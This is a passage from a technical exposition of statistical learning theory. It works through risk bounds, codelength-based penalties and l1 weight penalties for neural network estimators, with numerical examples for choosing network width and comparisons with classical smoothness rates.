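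*Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes* identifies a gap in the proof of the lower bound, for which Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (2008) published a correction. It also proves fast rates for non-convex classes when the target is not too close to any function with more than one nearest member of the class. In the two-constant example, the two constants are equally near the target only when μ = 0. If μ = 0.5, the probability of choosing the wrong constant is below one in a million with 100 examples.

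### Noise with exponential tails

The third theorem, from Klusowski and Barron, allows unbounded noise. The noise must satisfy Bernstein's moment condition,

E(|W|^k | X) ≤ ½ k! η^(k−2) Var(W | X) for k = 3, 4, …,

with conditional variance at most σ². If |W| ≤ M, the condition holds with η = M/3. For double-exponential noise, with density proportional to exp(−|w|/s), it holds with equality for η = s. It excludes distributions with heavier tails, such as Student's t.

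The candidates again form a countable list with codelengths that satisfy the Kraft inequality, and K is a bound on |f(x) − f*(x)| for every candidate. Choose any positive δ₁ and δ₂, set τ = (1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂), and let the penalty be κL(f) with

κ = (1 + δ₁/2)(1 + 2/δ₁)K²/(2τ) + 2(1 + 1/δ₂)σ² + 2Kη.

Then

E‖f̂ − f*‖² ≤ τ min_f { ‖f − f*‖² + κL(f)/n }.

With δ₁ = δ₂ = 1/2, τ is 2.25 and κ is about 1.39K² + 6σ² + 2Kη. For responses in an interval of length 1 we can take K = 1, σ² = 1/4 and η = 1/3, which gives κ = 3.56 and a coefficient of 8.0 on L(f)/n. The direct calculation for bounded responses gave 1.75 and 5.25, so the more general proof has somewhat worse constants.

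The proof introduces a second sample X′₁, …, X′_n, independent of the training data, that the estimator never uses. Let Q(f) be the average of (f − f*)² over the training inputs and Q′(f) its average over the second sample. Because f̂ does not depend on the second sample, the expectation of Q′(f̂) is the risk. The average excess loss is

U_n(f) = Q(f) − 2N(f), where N(f) = (1/n) Σ W_i (f(X_i) − f*(X_i)).

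The proof therefore needs to bound both Q′ − Q, which involves only the inputs, and N, which involves the noise.

The difference Q′(f) − Q(f) is the average of

T_i = (f(X′_i) − f*(X′_i))² − (f(X_i) − f*(X_i))².

Exchanging X_i and X′_i reverses the sign of T_i but leaves the joint distribution of the two samples unchanged. We can therefore multiply each T_i by an independent random sign Z_i, equal to 1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each, without changing the expectation of any maximum over f. Now fix both samples, so that only the signs are random. The inequality (e^x + e^(−x))/2 ≤ exp(x²/2) gives, for any κ₁ > 0,

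E exp( Σ Z_i T_i/κ₁ ) ≤ exp( Σ T_i²/(2κ₁²) ).

Let S(f) be the average of the T_i². Moving the right-hand side into the exponent on the left yields

E exp( Σ Z_i T_i/κ₁ − nS(f)/(2κ₁²) ) ≤ 1.

This holds for each candidate separately. Bounding the maximum by a sum weighted by exp(−L(f)) and applying Jensen's inequality, as in Li's proof, gives

E max_f { Q′(f) − Q(f) − κ₁L(f)/n − S(f)/(2κ₁) } ≤ (κ₁/n) log Σ_f exp(−L(f)) ≤ 0.

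The variance term S must not appear in the final penalty, because it depends on the unknown target and the second sample. But each T_i is a difference of two numbers between 0 and K², so T_i² is at most K² times their sum. Averaging gives S ≤ K²(Q + Q′). With κ₁ = 2.5K², the term S/(2κ₁) is at most (Q + Q′)/5, and the inequality becomes

E max_f { 0.8Q′(f) − 1.2Q(f) − 2.5K²L(f)/n } ≤ 0.

The squared errors have absorbed the variance term, so the coefficients on Q′ and Q are now unequal. The ratio of these coefficients, 1.5, is the factor 1 + δ₁ in τ. If the only bound on S were a constant, the best κ₁ would be of order √(n/L), and the penalty per example would be of order √(L/n), as in structural risk minimisation.

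The noise term has a similar proof, without random signs because the noise already has mean zero. With the inputs fixed, Bernstein's condition implies

E exp(tW) ≤ exp( t²σ²/(2(1 − η|t|)) ) for |t| < 1/η.

The same use of Jensen and Kraft gives

E max_f { N(f) − (3σ² + Kη)L(f)/n − Q(f)/6 } ≤ 0.

Adding 3.6 times this inequality to the previous one changes the coefficient of Q from −1.2 to −1.8. The terms −1.8Q + 3.6N equal −1.8U_n, so the result compares Q′ with the training criterion. Dividing by 0.8 gives the condition on the maximum, with τ = 1.8/0.8 = 2.25 and Q′ in place of ‖f − f*‖².

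The direct proof for bounded responses shows that the second sample is not essential when the list is fixed in advance. With a second sample, however, both samples are fixed while the signs vary, so the list and codelengths can depend on all 2n inputs, provided that exchanging X_i and X′_i does not change them. Klusowski and Barron note that their argument adapts to such covers, and Cheang and Barron use the same kind of comparison for step networks.

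When the noise is unbounded, a statistician who knows that |f*| ≤ B can clip every candidate to [−B, B] before fitting. Then K = 2B, and the penalty constant does not depend on n. Klusowski and Barron instead fit networks without clipping and truncate the result at a level B_n. Truncation can increase the squared error on a training example only if |Y_i| > B_n, so B_n must be high enough that such responses are rare. It must exceed B by a term of order √(log n) if the noise has Gaussian-like tails, or log n if the tails are exponential. Since K = B + B_n, the penalty constant grows like log n in the first case and (log n)² in the second.

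Suppose that the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, B = 1/2 and n = 10,000. If the level is set √(2 log n) = 4.3 above B, the probability that any response exceeds it is below one in five, and K is 5.3 instead of 1. The exponential-moment bound holds with η = 0 for this noise, so κ rises from 7.4 to about 45. Clipping the networks before the fit avoids this sixfold increase, but the search must then be over clipped networks.

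## Choosing the number of hidden units

### The best trade-off

The approximation error of a network falls like 1/m, while the penalty per example grows in proportion to m. Leaving aside a constant factor, the risk bound for m units is therefore

c²/m + B² m d log n / n.

Here c is the variation of the target, or an upper bound on it such as C_f. The constant B² converts nats into units of squared error and depends on the range of the responses. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives c²/m² = B² d log n / n, so the best number of units is

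m = (c/B) √(n/(d log n)).

At this m the two terms are equal, and their sum is

2cB √(d log n / n).

With ten inputs, a million examples and c = B = 1, d log n is 138 and the best m is 85.

| Units m | c²/m | m d log n / n | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1000 | 0.0014 | 0.101 |
| 40 | 0.0250 | 0.0055 | 0.031 |
| 85 | 0.0118 | 0.0117 | 0.024 |
| 170 | 0.0059 | 0.0235 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.1382 | 0.139 |

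The bound is flat near its minimum: using k times too many or too few units multiplies it by (k + 1/k)/2, so an error by a factor of 2 raises it by only 25 per cent. A network with 85 units has 1,021 parameters, or about one per thousand examples. Barron notes that the search can stop at m = n/d (100,000 here) without affecting the bound, and that the best m is typically much smaller. Because the best m grows roughly like √n, four times as much data allows almost twice as many units and almost halves the bound. With 100 inputs instead of ten, the best m falls to 27 and the bound rises to 0.074.

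### The same example with full constants

The figure of 0.024 is not a guarantee, because the theorems have larger constants. Theorem 2 of Cheang and Barron, the result for step units, states its constants explicitly. Suppose that the responses and all the functions lie between −1 and 1, that the outer weights have total absolute value at most c = 1, and that the target belongs to the convex class 𝒞. Then B̄ = 2(1 + 1) = 4, so the penalty multiplies each nat by B̄² = 16. The approximation term is 4/m. With a million examples, each unit takes

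11 log(2en/11) + log(en²/2) = 144 + 28 = 172 nats.

The quantity to minimise is therefore close to

4/m + 16 × 172m/1,000,000 = 4/m + 0.00275m.

The best m is 38, where each term is about 0.105. The rest of the penalty, which includes the description of m, adds 0.0002, so R_n is 0.210. The theorem's risk bound is 4R_n + 4B̄²/n, which comes to 0.84 because the second term is negligible. Since the target lies between −1 and 1, an estimator that always predicts zero has risk at most 1.

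The full bound is about 36 times the simplified one. The multiplier of R_n contributes a factor of 4. The optimised sum is proportional to the square root of each coefficient, so the 4 in the approximation term contributes a factor of 2 and the 16 in the penalty a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 1.12 arises because each unit takes 172 nats instead of 138.

| Examples n | Units, simplified | Bound, simplified | Units, full | Bound, full |
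|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.19 | 5 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 0.068 | 13 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 85 | 0.024 | 38 | 0.84 |
| 10,000,000 | 249 | 0.0080 | 111 | 0.29 |
| 100,000,000 | 737 | 0.0027 | 328 | 0.098 |

Both bounds fall by a factor of almost 9 between a million and a hundred million examples, so the simplified formula correctly describes the effect of more data. But it is badly wrong about the sample size at which the guarantee becomes useful. The full bound drops below 1 at just under 700,000 examples and reaches 0.024 at about two billion. Because the bound falls only like 1/√n, making the constants 36 times larger means that 2,000 times as many examples are needed to reach the same value. None of these figures estimates the actual risk, which may be far smaller than either bound.

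When d log n is close to n, even the simplified bound is empty. With 1,000 inputs and 10,000 examples, d log n is 9,210. The formula then recommends a single unit and gives a bound of 1.92, when predicting zero guarantees 1. Images reach this regime easily. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and with a million such images the best choice is three units, with a bound of 0.75. Barron's proof treats these cases separately: if md exceeds n/log n, the theorem is true only because functions clipped to a known interval cannot be wrong by more than a constant. (Klusowski and Barron have other bounds for this regime, in which d enters only through its logarithm but the risk falls more slowly with n.)

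### Letting the data choose

The formula for the best m contains c, which the statistician does not know. Suppose C_f is 5, but the statistician assumes it is 1 and fits 85 units. With the simplified constants, the bound is 25/85 + 0.012 = 0.31, whereas the best choice, 425 units, gives 0.12. The opposite mistake, fitting 425 units when C_f is 1, gives 0.061 instead of 0.024.

Theorem 3 in Barron's 1994 paper assumes a known bound C on C_f. The estimator is the least squares fit over a grid of networks with m units and outer weights whose absolute values sum to at most C. Its risk is of order C²/m + (md/n) log n. If C_f exceeds C, the theorem does not apply, since the grid may contain no good approximation to the target.

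Barron removes this assumption by fitting a network for every integer C and adding a penalty based on a codelength for C, such as 2 log(1 + C). Theorem 4 also covers choosing m from the data, for instance with a codelength of the same form, and allows more general penalties on the weights. The resulting estimator does not require knowing C_f or the best m, and its risk is still of order C_f √(d log n / n).

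The proof needs very little beyond the earlier theorems. The index of resolvability is at most its value at the candidate that someone who knew C_f would have chosen, so the only additional cost is the description of m and C. For 425 units and C = 5, this is

2 log 426 + 2 log 6 = 15.7 nats,

while the units themselves take 58,700 nats at d log n each. With a million examples, the extra nats add 0.000016 to a bound of 0.12. A larger C also calls for a finer grid, but this adds only a multiple of log C to the description of each parameter.

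The same estimator has a smaller risk bound when the target is easier to approximate than C_f suggests. If the target is itself a network with five units, the approximation error is zero at m = 5, and the bound is 5 × 138/1,000,000 = 0.0007. This is 34 times smaller than the general bound for c = 1, and it falls almost like 1/n instead of 1/√n. In this example, the bound is smaller than the general one for any target with fewer than about 170 units.

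The statistician must still know the range or the tails of the responses to set the penalty constant. Cheang and Barron's theorem allows m to be chosen from the data but fixes the total outer weight c in advance. *Approximation and Estimation for High-Dimensional Deep Learning Networks* (2018) describes an adaptive bound for networks with several hidden layers, in which the penalty is proportional to a measure of the fitted network's weights. The target need not belong to the class of networks, provided that some networks in the class approximate it well.

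### What it means to resolve a target

Barron and colleagues say that the candidate attaining the index of resolvability "best resolves the target for the given sample size". A detail of the target is worth describing only if doing so reduces the squared error by more than the codelength per example it adds. With B = 1, a hidden unit is therefore worth adding only if it reduces the squared error by more than d log n / n.

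For example, let the ten inputs be uniform on the cube [−1, 1]^10, and let

f*(x) = a₁ sgn(x₁) + a₂ sgn(x₂) + a₃ sgn(x₃),

where sgn(x) is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. Choose the coefficients so that their squares are 0.2, 0.02 and 0.002. The three units are orthogonal, so leaving one out adds the square of its coefficient to the error. The candidates are the networks that can be built from these three units.

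| Examples n | Cost of one unit | Units in the best candidate | Index | Cost of all three units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | none | 0.222 | 1.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.069 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.207 |
| 10,000 | 0.0092 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| 100,000 | 0.0012 | 3 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |

With 100 examples, the best candidate is the zero function. The full target is in the list and has no approximation error, but its complexity penalty is six times the entire error of predicting zero. As n grows, the best candidate includes more of the target's units, largest first, and with 100,000 examples it is the full target. Most targets are not finite networks, so the number of units in their best candidate grows without limit. It grows like about √(n/(d log n)) when the approximation error with m units falls like 1/m.

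The penalised estimate makes the same trade-off on the sample, so a small selected network is weak evidence that the target is simple. The network may be small only because the sample is too small to justify a longer description.

### When width grows in proportion to the data

The number of parameters in the best network, roughly md, grows like √n in Barron's bound. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, reach a different conclusion from a similar trade-off. They generate binary labels from an infinitely wide ReLU network with random weights and study a Bayesian predictor based on a network of finite width. With m for the width and n for the number of examples, their bound on the excess logarithmic loss is

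(dK/(2n)) log(1 + m/K) · (log(36eKn) + (2/d) log(2m)) + 3K/m.

The constant K controls how widely the target's outer weight is spread over its units. The misspecification error, 3K/m, again falls like 1/m, but the estimation error now grows only logarithmically with m, so a much wider network is best. For d = 10, K = 100 and a million examples, the bound is smallest at about 23,000 units.

The logarithm comes from how Jeon and Van Roy construct the finite network. They draw its m units at random from those of the target, with probabilities proportional to the absolute outer weights, so a few heavily weighted units are drawn repeatedly. On average, 23,000 draws yield only about 540 distinct units. Describing each distinct unit takes a number of nats proportional to d, much as in Barron's theory, but describing a repeated unit takes few. Barron's bound counts every unit separately and holds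 for the worst target in a class, while Jeon and Van Roy average over random targets whose weight is concentrated on a few units.

They then fix a computing budget equal to the number of parameters times the number of examples. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound is smallest when both numbers grow like the square root of the budget, and so in proportion to each other. This agrees with the rule Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested from experiments on large language models. The best width therefore depends on how weight is distributed in the target, and √(n/(d log n)) is not a general law for neural networks.

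### Comparison with smoothness classes

Classical theory assumes that the target has s derivatives of bounded size. The smallest worst-case risk that any estimator can achieve is then of order

n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

With ten inputs and two derivatives, the exponent in the classical rate is 4/14, or about 0.29. Apart from the logarithm, the exponent in the network bound is 0.5 for any number of inputs. Reducing the risk bound by a factor of ten therefore takes about 3,200 times as much data at the classical rate and slightly more than 100 times as much at the network rate.

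The faster rate does not guarantee a smaller bound at a given sample size. If we set the unknown constant in the classical rate to 1, that rate gives 0.019 for a million examples, while the simplified network bound gives 0.024. The two are equal at about three million examples.

The comparison also involves two different sets of functions, because a finite C_f neither implies two derivatives nor follows from them. Consider the function

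f(x) = Σ_k 2^(−k) k^(−2) cos(2^k π x₁),

with the sum over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The wave with index k contributes π/k² to C_f, so C_f is at most π³/6, or 5.2. Differentiating twice multiplies each wave by 4^k π². The amplitudes then grow without limit, and f has no square-integrable second derivative.

Let f(x) = (1/4 − |x|²)³ inside the ball of radius 1/2 and zero outside it. This function has two continuous derivatives everywhere, but in ten dimensions its Fourier magnitude falls only like r^(−8.5), where r is the length of the frequency vector. The integral for C_f is finite only if the magnitude falls faster than r^(−11), so C_f is infinite and the network bound does not apply.

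Metric entropy gives a fairer comparison. By Mao and Xu's estimate, the class with a bounded first Fourier moment is about as small as the class with six derivatives when there are ten inputs. Substituting s = 6 in the classical formula gives an exponent of 12/22 = 0.545, slightly better than Barron's 0.5. Ma and Yang (2026) prove in *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* that 0.545 is the best possible exponent for the class with a bounded first moment. Judged by these exponents, the class is as hard to learn as one with six derivatives, and far easier than one with two.

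Barron's theorem gives a faster rate because a bound on C_f excludes most functions with two derivatives, including the bump above. No estimator, neural or otherwise, can improve on the exponent 0.29 for all functions with two derivatives.

The penalised estimator can still be used when C_f is infinite, since the risk theorems hold for any target in the known range. What changes is the approximation error. Barron cites a result of McCaffrey and Gallant that sigmoidal networks with fixed internal weights come close to the best rate for the classical smoothness classes. If the approximation error falls like m^(−2s/d), minimising

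m^(−2s/d) + m d log n / n

gives a bound that falls like n^(−2s/(2s+d)), up to logarithmic factors. With two derivatives, ten inputs, a million examples and all constants set to 1, the best m is about 300 and the bound is 0.14. The statistician uses the same penalty in both cases and does not have to know which class contains the target.

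## Penalties that need no grid

Codelengths exist only for countable lists of candidates, but training algorithms adjust a network's weights over a continuum, and users often penalise the size of the weights instead of the number of units. A penalty such as λ times the total outer weight is not a codelength, so Li's theorem doesn't directly apply to it. Barron and colleagues consider it awkward to make users build a grid just for the theory, and they give a condition under which a penalty on a continuum has the same guarantee as a codelength.

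### A representative for every function

Take a countable list of functions with codelengths that satisfy the Kraft inequality. With the likelihood ratio ρ, the affinity A and the loss d from Li's proof, a penalty is valid if every candidate f has a representative g in the list such that

pen(f) ≥ 2L(g) + log(ρ(f)/ρ(g)) + n[d(f*, f) − d(f*, g)].

The last two terms make up the distortion. The first is the number of extra nats needed to describe the data with g instead of f. The second is positive if f is further from the target than g is. The statistician minimises the penalised criterion over the whole continuum without constructing the list, which is used only to prove that the penalty is large enough.

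With this condition, Li's proof needs only one change. Apply the condition to the estimate f̂ and its representative g, and rearrange:

n d(f*, f̂) ≤ 2 log[ √ρ(g) exp(−L(g)) / A(g)^n ] + { log(1/ρ(f̂)) + pen(f̂) }.

The first term concerns only g, which is in the list. Its value is therefore at most 2 log S, where S is the same sum over the list as before, and its expectation is at most zero. The term in braces is the criterion that f̂ minimises. Hence

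E d(f*, f̂) ≤ min_f { D(f*, f) + pen(f)/n },

where the minimum now runs over the uncountable class. The bound on how far the loss can exceed the redundancy on a single sample also carries over.

The representative g may depend on the data, since S includes every function in the list. This freedom matters, as a simple example shows. Let the candidates be all constants between −2 and 2, with Gaussian noise of variance 1, 10,000 examples and a target of 0. The list is a grid with spacing 0.02. If s = g − f is the rounding error and Ȳ is the average response, the distortion works out to

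ns²/4 − ns(Ȳ − (f + f*)/2).

Suppose Ȳ = 0 and f = 1.01. Rounding up to 1.02 gives a distortion of 50.75 nats, while rounding down to 1.00 gives −50.25. The average is only 0.25 because the terms linear in s cancel. For any f, we can likewise choose at random between its two neighbours, with probabilities that make the average rounding error zero. The average distortion is then at most 0.25 nats, so at least one neighbour has a distortion of at most 0.25 nats.

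The grid has 201 points, so a constant penalty of 2 log 201 + 0.25 = 10.9 nats is valid for every f. A constant penalty does not affect the fit, so the theorem covers ordinary maximum likelihood over the interval. The resulting bound on squared error is 4 × 10.9/10,000 = 0.0043. The sample mean has a risk of 0.0001, so the bound is correct but loose.

### Covers with variable complexity

Barron and colleagues call such a list a variable-complexity cover. Both the codelength and the distortion can differ from one function to another, whereas an ordinary epsilon-cover has one radius for the whole class and gives every element the same codelength, the log-cardinality. A variable-complexity cover can therefore handle classes with no finite cover at any radius, such as all linear combinations of a dictionary with unlimited coefficients. Functions with large coefficients have representatives with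 long descriptions.

Distortion also differs from a distance in that it can be negative, as when 1.01 was rounded down. We can still use a metric cover to verify the condition when closeness in the metric guarantees a small distortion. In the example, however, guaranteeing a small distortion for rounding in either direction would require a much finer grid.

The closest analogy is Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory, which studies how to compress signals when some error is acceptable. An encoder replaces the signal with an entry from a codebook, and a longer codeword allows a smaller error. Here the list is the codebook, and a penalty is valid if it is at least the smallest attainable value of twice the codelength plus the distortion.

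The distortion uses the loss d for the same reason Li's theorem does. If it used Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, the log-likelihood comparison would have mean zero, but bounding its fluctuations would require conditions on the variance of the log-density ratios. The affinity involves only square roots of density ratios, whose expectations never exceed 1.

### Validity of a penalty on total weight

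The main application is the ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the outer weights. Barron and colleagues prove its validity for density estimation. The data are n independent observations X_1, …, X_n, without responses, and the model density is

p_f(x) = p_0(x) exp(f(x)) / c_f.

Here p_0 is a fixed reference density, and c_f makes the total probability equal to 1. The function f is a linear combination of finitely many dictionary functions, each at most 1 in absolute value. Let p be the number of signed terms, counting each function, its negative and the zero function, and let V_f be the variation of f.

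The list of representatives consists of all sums

g(x) = δ Σ_{k=1}^{K} h_k(x),

where each h_k is one of the p signed terms, K is any positive whole number and δ is a fixed step size. A term may occur more than once. Describing the K terms takes K log p nats, and K log 2 nats are enough to describe K itself, since the sum of 2^(−K) over K is 1. The codelength is therefore L(g) = K log(2p). There is no need to describe any coefficients, because every unit has outer weight δ.

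To find a representative of f, we set K equal to V_f/δ, rounded up, and draw K terms independently. In each draw, we choose a dictionary function with probability equal to its absolute coefficient in f divided by Kδ, and give it the sign of that coefficient. Any remaining probability goes to the zero function. The average of g(x) over the draws is again f(x). This is the sampling argument behind the 1/m approximation rate.

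In this model the normalising constants cancel, and the distortion becomes

Σ_{i=1}^{n} (f(X_i) − g(X_i)) + 2n log E exp((g(X) − f(X))/2).

The expectation is over a new X whose density is proportional to √(p_f p_{f*}). When we average over the random draws, the first sum becomes zero because g has mean f at every observation. For the second term, Jensen's inequality lets us take the average inside the logarithm. At each x, the exponential is a product of K independent factors, one for each term drawn.

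Hoeffding's inequality bounds these factors. If a random variable has mean zero and lies in an interval of length ℓ, the expectation of its exponential is at most exp(ℓ²/8). Each drawn term contributes δh_k(x)/2 to the exponent, which lies between −δ/2 and δ/2, so ℓ = δ. The product of the K factors is at most exp(Kδ²/8), and the average distortion is at most nKδ²/4. At least one draw does no worse than the average, so f has a representative for which doubled codelength plus distortion is at most

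K(2 log(2p) + nδ²/4).

Since K is at most V_f/δ + 1, the penalty

(V_f/δ + 1)(2 log(2p) + nδ²/4)

is valid. A small δ approximates f closely but needs many terms. The coefficient of V_f is smallest at δ = √(8 log(2p)/n), where the codelength and the distortion contribute equally. The penalty is then λV_f + 4 log(2p), with

λ/n = √(2 log(2p)/n).

The constant 4 log(2p) doesn't change which function minimises the criterion, so the statistician can use λV_f alone. Any larger λ is also valid. The risk bound is

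E d(f*, f̂) ≤ min_f { D(f*, f) + λV_f/n } + 4 log(2p)/n.

For example, let p = 1,000,000 and n = 100,000. The best step size is 0.034, and the penalty for functions of different variation is as follows.

| Variation V_f | Terms K in the representative | Codelength in nats | λV_f/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 44 | 0.0017 |
| 1 | 30 | 435 | 0.0170 |
| 10 | 294 | 4,266 | 0.1703 |

If the target has variation 1, its own penalty gives a risk bound of 0.0170 plus a remainder of 0.0006. Although there are ten times as many signed terms as observations, the bound depends on p only through its logarithm, so increasing p to 10^12 raises the main term only to 0.0238. For a target of variation 10, a simpler function may attain the minimum. Barron and colleagues note that the index favours approximations of smaller variation until n is large compared with V_{f*}² log p.

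These figures bound a divergence between densities, so they are not comparable with the squared-error bounds for regression. If the divergence is 0.0176, the probabilities that the estimated and true densities assign to any event differ by at most √0.0176, or about 0.13.

### Infinite dictionaries

The hidden units of a neural network form an infinite dictionary, so log p is infinite. The remedy is to replace each drawn unit with a nearby unit from a finite cover of the dictionary. If every unit is within ε of some unit in the cover at every input, these replacements change g by at most Kδε everywhere. This adds at most 2nKδε to the distortion, or roughly 2εV_f per example.

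The penalty per example is already of order V_f √(log p/n), so a precision of ε = 1/√n adds nothing to its order. If the number of units in the cover grows like (1/ε)^d, it is about n^(d/2) at this precision. Barron and colleagues accordingly replace log p by (d/2) log n, which turns the main term into

V_f √(d log n / n).

This is the rate of the unit-counting penalty. For ten inputs, a million examples and variation 1, the formula gives 0.012.

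The grid from Barron's 1994 paper shows the effect of the constants. For units with slope and height at most 1, internal weights with |a|₁ ≤ 1 and shifts between −1 and 1, a grid with precision 0.001 takes 86 nats for the internal weights and 7.6 for the shift. With the signs and the description of K, log(2p) is about 95, so the main term is 0.0138. Rounding can change a unit's input by up to 0.002 in total, which adds 0.004 to the penalty per example. The total is 0.018, about one and a half times the simplified value.

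The estimator still adjusts the internal weights continuously, and the cover affects only the value of λ. That value depends on the range of the internal weights because the range determines the size of the cover. Step units have no finite cover in the sup norm, so they need a different argument.

### Counting units or penalising weight

The two penalties measure different properties of a network. If we replace one unit with two copies, each with half the outer weight, the function and the total weight stay the same but the number of units increases by one. A penalty on total weight therefore does not limit the number of units.

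For ReLU units, penalising the squares of all the weights is also equivalent to penalising total outer weight, with each unit's internal weights and shift scaled to length 1. Multiplying a unit's internal weights and shift by t > 0 and dividing its outer weight by t leaves the function unchanged but can change the sum of squares. That sum is smallest when the absolute outer weight equals the Euclidean length of the internal weights and shift, and it is then twice the product of the two. This product is the unit's absolute outer weight after its internal weights and shift are rescaled to length 1.

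We can compare the two penalties on the three-unit target from the previous section, which has orthogonal units with squared coefficients 0.2, 0.02 and 0.002. With the simplified constants, a penalty on the number of units adds q = d log n / n for each unit. The corresponding penalty on the total weight V is 2V√q, because this is the smallest value of V²/m + mq over m.

With the weight penalty, the best candidate keeps a unit exactly when its coefficient a satisfies a² > q, and it reduces |a| by √q for each unit it keeps. Under the counting penalty, the best candidate keeps the same units, but the two indices are very different.

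| Examples n | Units kept by both | Index, counting units | Index, penalising weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.188 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.097 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 0.0035 | 0.040 |

The weight penalty penalises a large coefficient more than a small one, even though each belongs to a single unit. With 10,000 examples, the best candidate reduces the largest coefficient from 0.45 to 0.35. Once the network includes all three units, the counting index falls almost as fast as 1/n, while the weight index falls at the slower rate √(log n/n).

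Penalising the number of units is never much worse by this measure than penalising the weights. For any function f of variation V, random sampling gives a network of m units whose expected squared distance from the target is at most ‖f − f*‖² + V²/m. With the best m, the network's index is at most ‖f − f*‖² + 2V√q, apart from rounding m to a whole number. This bound equals the value of f under the weight penalty.

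The advantage of penalising weight is computational. For a finite dictionary, squared error plus an ℓ1 penalty is a convex function of the outer weights, while penalising the number of units requires a search over subsets. A greedy algorithm can solve the ℓ1 problem one term at a time, if it can find a good unit at each step. The comparison above assumes that the statistician can perform both minimisations exactly, which is often unrealistic for unit counting.

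### Least squares over a continuum

The first extension to continuous weights used least squares. In *Convergence Rates for Single Hidden Layer Feedforward Networks*, McCaffrey and Gallant modified existing bounds on estimation error to get a general theorem for calculating convergence rates. According to Barron, least squares over a bounded continuum of weights then has the same risk bound as the grid, of order C²/m + (md/n) log n.

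McCaffrey and Gallant applied the theorem to smooth targets. They used networks that can reproduce Fourier series, so they could bound the approximation error with known results on Fourier approximation. As the number of square-integrable derivatives increases, the rate for the unsquared error approaches n^(−1/2), or 1/n for squared error. Unlike Barron's risk bounds, these rates hold in probability rather than for the expected error.

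For bounded responses, replacing each function with a nearby one on a grid gives the same conclusion. If all functions are clipped to an interval of length b, and f differs from its nearest grid function g by at most η everywhere, then replacing f by g changes the average training error and the squared distance from the target by at most 2bη each. If η is of order 1/n, these changes add only a constant to the penalty.

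In the earlier example of networks with five units and ten inputs, fitted to 10,000 examples with b = 1, a grid precision of 1/n gives a codelength of 742 nats instead of 441, and η is at most 0.0004. With Barron's penalty constant λ = 3, the codelength contributes 2,226 to the penalty, and the two changes add at most 13. The proof therefore needs a larger penalty to search the continuum, but one of the same order. Since the penalty is the same for all networks of a given size, plain least squares over the bounded weights has this guarantee.

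The argument needs bounded weights because a finite grid cannot cover an unbounded region. In 1994 Barron suggested that the argument might extend to penalties that vary continuously with the weights, with no limit on the size of the weights. Cong Huang, Gerald Cheang and Barron developed such a result for ℓ1-penalised least squares in a 2008 manuscript, *Risk of penalized least squares, greedy selection and ℓ1-penalization from flexible function libraries*.

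### Klusowski and Barron's truncated estimator

Using those techniques with some corrections, Klusowski and Barron prove a general theorem for least squares with unbounded noise. Let Tf be the function f truncated to the range from −B_n to B_n. As before, U_n(f) is the average excess loss on the training examples. Write Q′(f, g) for the average squared difference between f and g on the unused second sample. The condition on the penalty is that every f has a representative g in a countable list such that

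pen(f)/n ≥ κL(g)/n + U_n(Tg) − U_n(f) + Q′(Tf, Tg),

where κ is the penalty constant in the theorem for countable lists. The estimator f̂ minimises the penalised criterion over the continuum, and the statistician truncates it afterwards. Its risk satisfies

E‖Tf̂ − f*‖² ≤ (τ + 1) min_f { ‖f − f*‖² + E pen(f)/n }.

The constant for a countable list was τ. To see where the additional 1 comes from, compare f̂ with its representative g on the second sample. The inequality (u + v)² ≤ (1 + 1/τ)u² + (1 + τ)v² gives

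Q′(Tf̂, f*) ≤ (1 + 1/τ)Q′(Tg, f*) + (1 + τ)Q′(Tf̂, Tg).

By the countable theorem, Q′(Tg, f*) is at most τ[U_n(Tg) + κL(g)/n] plus a term whose expectation is at most zero. After substitution, every remaining term has the factor τ + 1, and the condition on the penalty bounds their sum by (τ + 1)[U_n(f̂) + pen(f̂)/n]. Since f̂ minimises the criterion, the theorem follows. With τ = 2.25, the leading constant rises to 3.25, but the condition no longer involves the unknown target, which cancels in the difference between the two excess losses.

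Random sampling verifies the condition for an ℓ1 penalty. If g is drawn as in the density proof, its average is f. On each training example, the average of (Y − g)² is then (Y − f)² plus the variance of g, because the linear term cancels. That variance is at most δV_f. The second sample contributes at most the same amount, so the total distortion per example is at most 2δV_f. If all responses lie within the truncation range, truncation can only reduce this distortion.

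For a finite dictionary of p signed terms, the penalty per example therefore has to be at least

V_f[ 2δ + κ log(2p)/(nδ) ] + κ log(2p)/n.

With the best δ, the coefficient of V_f is √(8κ log(2p)/n). In the earlier example, p = 1,000,000, n = 100,000 and the variation is 1. If the responses lie between −1/2 and 1/2, κ is 3.56 when τ = 2.25. The penalty per example is then 0.065 and the risk bound is 0.21, barely below the 0.25 that a constant function guarantees. With a million examples, the bound is 0.066. The order √(log p/n) is the same as for density estimation, but the constants are much worse.

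If some responses exceed the truncation level B_n, Klusowski and Barron add a term to the penalty equal to twice the sum of Y_i² − B_n² over those responses. This term is the same for every f, so it affects only the bound, and it is negligible in expectation when B_n is high enough. For an infinite dictionary, they cover the units in root mean square distance over the training inputs and the second sample combined. Replacing units by their neighbours in the cover adds at most 8B_nVε to the penalty per example, where ε is the precision of the cover and V is the total weight of the representative. This increase is again linear in ε, so ε of order 1/√n suffices.

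### Gains from similar units

Stratified sampling exploits the similarity between units in a dictionary, which independent draws do not. If K₀ balls of radius ε₀ cover the dictionary, we can draw units separately from each ball, in proportion to the weight that f places there, so that only differences within a ball contribute to the variance. Barron and colleagues state that this replaces the approximation bound V²/K with ε₀²V²/(K − K₀).

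For step units on [0, 1] with uniform inputs, 100 evenly spaced steps cover the dictionary with ε₀² = 0.005. With K = 200 and V = 1, the bound falls from 0.005 to 0.00005.

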